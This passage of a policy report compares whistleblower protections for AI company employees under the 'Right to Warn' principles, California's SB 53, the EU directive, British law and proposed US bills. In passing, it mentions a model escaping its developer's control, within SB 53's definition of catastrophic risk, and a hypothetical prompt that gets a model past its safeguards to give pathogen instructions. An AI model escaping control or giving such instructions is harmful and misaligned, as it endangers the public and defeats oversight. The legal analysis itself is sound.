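The anonymous process that SB 53 requires reaches the board, but not the regulators or independent organization that the letter also names. A report could take almost three months to reach the board. An employee can report separately to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and SB 53 protects her from retaliation if she does. The law does not require the process to be verifiably anonymous.

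Few people have a right to use the channel. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem may not qualify. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. OpenAI's Integrity Line is less restrictive, since anyone who works for the company can use it.

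In November 2025 the European Union launched a tool through which whistleblowers can securely report concerns under its AI Act, according to Transformer. Reports go directly to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises the most capable general-purpose models, so companies cannot filter them. Without the companies' help, the tool gives whistleblowers a channel to one of the three recipients the principle names, a regulator. But it is meant for breaches of the act, so a concern about lawful conduct may get no further than it would with an American regulator.

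### Who could be the independent organization

Saunders wants a body that has no incentive from the company to play down problems and must protect the confidential information it receives. He also wants it to be credible enough to announce, without giving details, that it has received several confidential concerns and thinks the company is behaving irresponsibly on a particular issue.

The government body in his good example resembles the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the US Commerce Department. CAISSI is independent of the companies but may not be independent of politics. Its officials were recently told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An employee whose concern might embarrass the administration as well as her employer would have reason to hesitate before reporting it there.

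METR is the obvious candidate among private groups. It belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, along with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, founded by the former OpenAI employee Miles Brundage. In September 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI offered to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, the forum published its conditions. They included access to the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). An organization receiving employees' concerns would need all three.

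Private evaluators have credibility problems too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a major threat. Funding is another problem. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That body is an even weaker candidate because the companies it would judge are founding it.

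AIWI runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. It could help an employee decide whether her concern is justified, but it can't investigate the company.

Whoever takes the role would need to be free to speak publicly, which the companies have resisted. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets. Weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be free to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had agreed. One person with knowledge of past dealings said that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need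 to judge a model's risk.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic said evaluators it already knew decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and sign off on reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking a right of approval over entire reports. In most cases it takes out confidential details, and if the cuts are large, evaluators can tell readers so.

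Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were getting access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six evaluators are involved and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

An independent organization could let a company remove trade secrets from its report and still issue the warning Saunders has in mind, which contains none. If the company had to approve the whole report, it could block the warning. Even without a veto, an evaluator that depends on a company for access may hesitate to offend it.

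Working inside the company also makes it harder for an evaluator to receive anonymous reports. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. Staff could then hardly approach them unnoticed, so an embedded evaluator would still need a drop box that the company neither runs nor monitors.

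## Protecting those who go public as a last resort: the fourth principle

The fourth principle protects employees who publish confidential information about a risk as a last resort. They have to try an anonymous channel first, but only if their company has an adequate one.

By that test, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic would not have to wait before going public, because neither company's channel leads to a regulator or an independent organization. But neither company seems to have adopted the principle, so employees who relied on it today would have no promise to enforce.

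A company that adopted the fourth principle could not stop a business partner from suing an employee who revealed the partner's secrets too, nor could it stop prosecutors from bringing charges. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provisions, stealing trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison. However, prosecutors would have to show that the employee intended to benefit someone other than the secrets' owner economically, and few whistleblowers intend that.

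### What the principle leaves undefined

In Saunders's example of proper use of the principle, an employee called Eve reports a concern at a company with a 30-day deadline and hears nothing in that time. She then talks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as she can. In his example of misuse, Eve has an anonymous channel but doesn't try it, and instead posts a rant on Twitter that includes intellectual property.

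The case is harder if the company replies on day 29 that it has reviewed Eve's concern and is satisfied with its safeguards. If any reply counts as success, the company can remove her protection by sending a form letter, but if only a reply that satisfies Eve counts, she can go public whenever she disagrees. A company could avoid both problems by defining failure as a missed deadline, a reply without reasons, or a finding by the independent organization that the danger remains.

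Someone also has to decide whether a channel is adequate. Anyone can check who receives the reports, but it takes an expert to judge whether the channel would keep employees anonymous. The company has an interest in the answer, and so does an employee who already wants to talk to a reporter. An outside body could certify the channel in advance, so that employees would know whether it was adequate before they had anything to report.

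How long someone should wait before going public depends on the danger. Thirty days is fairly quick for an investigation into a company's testing practices, but too long if the company plans to release the model within days. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* contains no exception for emergencies once an adequate channel exists.

The signatories also did not say how much confidential information counts as necessary to reveal. Saunders adds that companies should not punish people for criticising the process or for claiming publicly that it has failed. Without that protection, a company could accept the principle and still fire anyone who tried to invoke it.

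### Objections to public disclosure

Leaks are the most serious worry, because competitors and hostile governments can read whatever is published and nobody can take it back. The third principle has an exception for trade secrets but the fourth does not, so a company that accepts the fourth agrees to tolerate some disclosures it could otherwise sue over.

An employee who goes public can limit the damage by giving each audience only the information it needs. Suppose she has found a prompt that makes a model give usable instructions for producing a pathogen, and the company plans to release the model anyway. The public needs to know that the safeguards fail, but only the company and the government need the prompt. If the company denied the problem, an independent organization that had seen the prompt could confirm her account.

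She could also be wrong, because a researcher sees only part of a company's work and may not know that another team has already fixed the flaw. The company might then be unable to correct her in public without revealing more secrets. Whistleblower laws usually deal with this through a reasonable-belief test, which protects an honest mistake that had some basis but not a reckless guess. The channel also helps, because it gives the company 30 days to tell her that the flaw has been fixed.

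Critics can also object that the principle lets employees judge their own case. Someone with a grudge could declare that the process had failed and then claim immunity. But otherwise the company would usually be the one judging its own process. A court or tribunal can review the employee's decision afterwards, and a fixed deadline gives it a clear standard to apply.

Probably the best argument for the fourth principle is that letting employees go public when a reporting channel fails gives the company a reason to make the channel work, which helps even employees who never go public. Saunders expects companies to design reporting processes and confidentiality rules that keep everything quiet, because they have an incentive to. He thinks nobody should ever need the last resort if the other processes are fair and responsive.

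### Public disclosure under EU and British law

European Union legislators have already had to answer most of these questions. Article 15 of the Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), protects public disclosure in two situations.

Under the first route, the employee must have reported to a public authority, either directly or after reporting internally, and received no appropriate action in time. Reporting only to her employer is not enough. A company has three months to act from the day it acknowledges the report, or from seven days after she made the report if it never acknowledges it. An authority also has three months, or six in duly justified cases.

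She can go public without waiting if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage. She can also do so if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve little, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

Under the directive, she is also not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. This extends to trade secrets. Member states must penalise people who knowingly publish false information, but not people who make reasonable mistakes.

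The directive's main limit is that it covers only "breaches", meaning acts that are unlawful under EU rules in certain areas or that defeat the purpose of those rules. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to infringements of the act, so an employee can use the directive's Article 15 to expose a company that breaks the AI Act. Her claim is much weaker if she fears something the act permits.

Britain's *Employment Rights Act 1996* does not require anyone to have broken a law. A worker qualifies if she reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that someone's health or safety is in danger or is likely to be. Of these statutes, it comes closest to the letter's "risk-related concern", although it would not cover some of the harms the signatories listed, such as deeper inequality.

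To go to the press under Section 43G, she must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, and she must not act for personal gain, so selling the story could cost her the protection. She must also meet one of three conditions:

- She has already reported substantially the same information to her employer or to a "prescribed person", usually a regulator that the government has designated for the subject.
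- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she reports to either.
- No prescribed person exists for the subject, and she reasonably believes that her employer is likely to conceal or destroy evidence.

Finally, going public must be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal considers how serious the danger is, whom the whistleblower told, what her employer did about her earlier report and whether she followed its reporting procedure. There is no fixed waiting period, so the test suits both slow and urgent dangers, but she can't be sure she is protected until a tribunal has ruled.

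Section 43H removes the need for an earlier report if the failure is "exceptionally serious", but her own belief that it is does not settle the matter. *Dismissing employees*, guidance for businesses in Northern Ireland, explains that under the equivalent rule there, only a tribunal or arbitrator can decide this, as a question of fact. She therefore takes a considerable risk if she does not report to her employer first.

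Section 43J voids any agreement so far as it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. Google DeepMind's British staff therefore already have some protection from the non-disparagement clause in their contracts, but only for disclosures that meet these tests. General criticism of the company's military work might not meet them.

### What American law protects

No American statute described here protects a warning to the press about a lawful danger. Federal trade-secret law gives whistleblowers only a narrow immunity. Under section 1833 of the U.S. Code, a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". She may also disclose it in a court filing under seal. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. It does not cover disclosures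 to journalists or warnings about dangers that break no law, and it does not by itself stop an employer from firing the whistleblower.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* points out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of listed companies if their disclosure involves securities or shareholder fraud. That would help someone who thought a company had misled investors about safety, but not someone who only thought a model was dangerous.

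California went further with SB 53, which protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk to the government even if the company has broken no law. They need reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, under the text that FindLaw publishes. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* gives the definition of catastrophic risk. The model must be foreseeably able to contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

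- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the threshold of more than 50 people unprecedented. New York's existing whistleblower protections cover significant harm to even one person. LawAI also notes that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the definition, however large. It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. The term could include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only part of the safety team.

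Legislators narrowed the bill late in the process. The draft that the California State Assembly analysed still covered contractors. The bill came out of committee on 29 August 2025 with an amendment that weakened it, and lawmakers had weakened it further by 5 September, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. A spokesman for Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said less than two weeks later that he could not recall many of the details.

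*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the result, but "illusion" goes too far. Any employee, covered or not, can now report a violation of SB 53 itself to the government. LawAI explains that this includes cases where a large developer makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its own published safety framework. Even *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with making companies post notices of employees' rights.

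### The federal proposals

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan Senate bill that Republican Chuck Grassley introduced that May, has a lower threshold. It would protect reports that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of violations of federal law and of security holes that could let someone steal advanced AI. The protection would extend to former employees and contractors, and would cover reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or superiors, but not to the public.

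Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal law has used this test for government employees for decades, and that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe. They imagine an employee who had foreseen the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and warned a government body. It is unclear whether current law would have given her any protection. Koch's organization, AIWI, supports the bill but wants Congress to strengthen it.

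In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House passed its version of the bill 216–212 on 22 July, but a 50–46 Senate vote was not enough to bring that chamber's version to the floor. By mid-September, according to the government watchdog POGO (2026), the two chambers were preparing to negotiate a joint text, possibly using only the Senate committee's version. That left the amendment without the floor vote its sponsors needed. Negotiators could still add its text, but there is no sign that it has become law.

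The Great American AI Act also contained whistleblower protections. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). On 23 July, Obernolte and others introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Its sponsors' summary emphasised audits, transparency and incident reporting (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

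### One case under each rule

Suppose an employee reasonably believes that a model could cause 20 deaths. Her company has broken no law. She reported the danger internally 30 days ago and has received no answer. She now wants to tell a regulator and then, if that fails, a journalist.

| Rule | Protection for telling a regulator | Protection for telling a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| The letter's principles | Yes | Yes, if the channel has failed or was never adequate |
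| EU directive | Only if the danger defeats the purpose of an EU rule | Only on the same condition, and if the danger is imminent or the regulator fails to act in time |
| British act | Yes, if the regulator is a prescribed person for this risk | Probably |
| SB 53 | No | No |
| US trade-secret immunity | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Probably | No |

In the EU, her difficulty is the lack of a breach. She could argue that ignoring a lethal danger defeats the purpose of the AI Act's safety rules, even if the company complied with their wording. She would not have to win that argument, because the directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that their information fell within its scope. If she had such grounds, she could go to a regulator immediately. Thirty days without a response to her internal report would not entitle her to go to the press,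 but she might qualify under the exception for urgent dangers because deaths are irreversible.

In Britain, her internal report meets one of the conditions in Section 43G. A tribunal would still ask whether 30 days was long enough to wait, and why she chose a journalist if a suitable regulator existed. If she went to a regulator that was not a prescribed person for this risk, she would have to pass the same test as if she had gone to the press.

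In California, 20 deaths alone would not meet the threshold, but serious injuries also count. If the same incident could seriously injure another 31 people, the total would be 51, and a covered employee could report it to the attorney general, provided it involved one of the three listed dangers. The month of silence might then be a separate violation, because SB 53 requires monthly updates on reports made through a large developer's anonymous process. Telling a journalist would remain unprotected. LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent.

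The proposed federal act would probably cover her report to a regulator, and the company's silence would help show that it had not responded appropriately. But she should be careful with trade secrets, because the existing immunity for disclosing them requires a suspected violation of law. It is unclear whether ignoring a danger that breaks no law would count as one just because it is an "AI violation" under the bill.

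### Proving retaliation

An employee whose report clearly qualifies for protection must still show that she was punished because of it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had committed "sexual discrimination against a male employee". She denies discriminating against anyone.

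The timing is suspicious but proves little, since a company can receive a genuine discrimination complaint in the same month as a safety objection. Knowing whether the complaint came before her objections, who investigated it and what they found would help, but OpenAI holds most of that evidence. If she had to prove the company's motive by herself, she could easily lose even if she was right about it.

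The EU directive would change this the most. An employee only has to show that she made a qualifying report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had duly justified grounds. Under SB 53, she must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The company then needs "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Under either rule, the investigation file would be central to her case, and OpenAI would have to produce convincing evidence of the discrimination. She would rightly lose if it did.

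She might not reach that stage in California, because child safety, though a risk-related concern in the letter's sense, is unlikely to meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The state's general whistleblower law has a similar burden of proof and covers all employees, but it would protect her only if she had reasonably believed that the launch would break a law.

A lawsuit can take years, but under SB 53 a court can stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider how the dismissal might frighten other covered employees. Courts can also award legal fees to employees who win. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI contrasts with the annual revenue of a "large" developer, defined as more than $500 million. An employee's claim for damages is therefore a more serious deterrent than the fine.

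Under the proposed federal act, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including her legal costs. The bill does not mention equity, so she might have to recover lost shares as part of her damages. The bill would also stop employers from enforcing agreements that send these disputes to private arbitration. She could put her case to a jury, and other employees could find out why the company had dismissed her.
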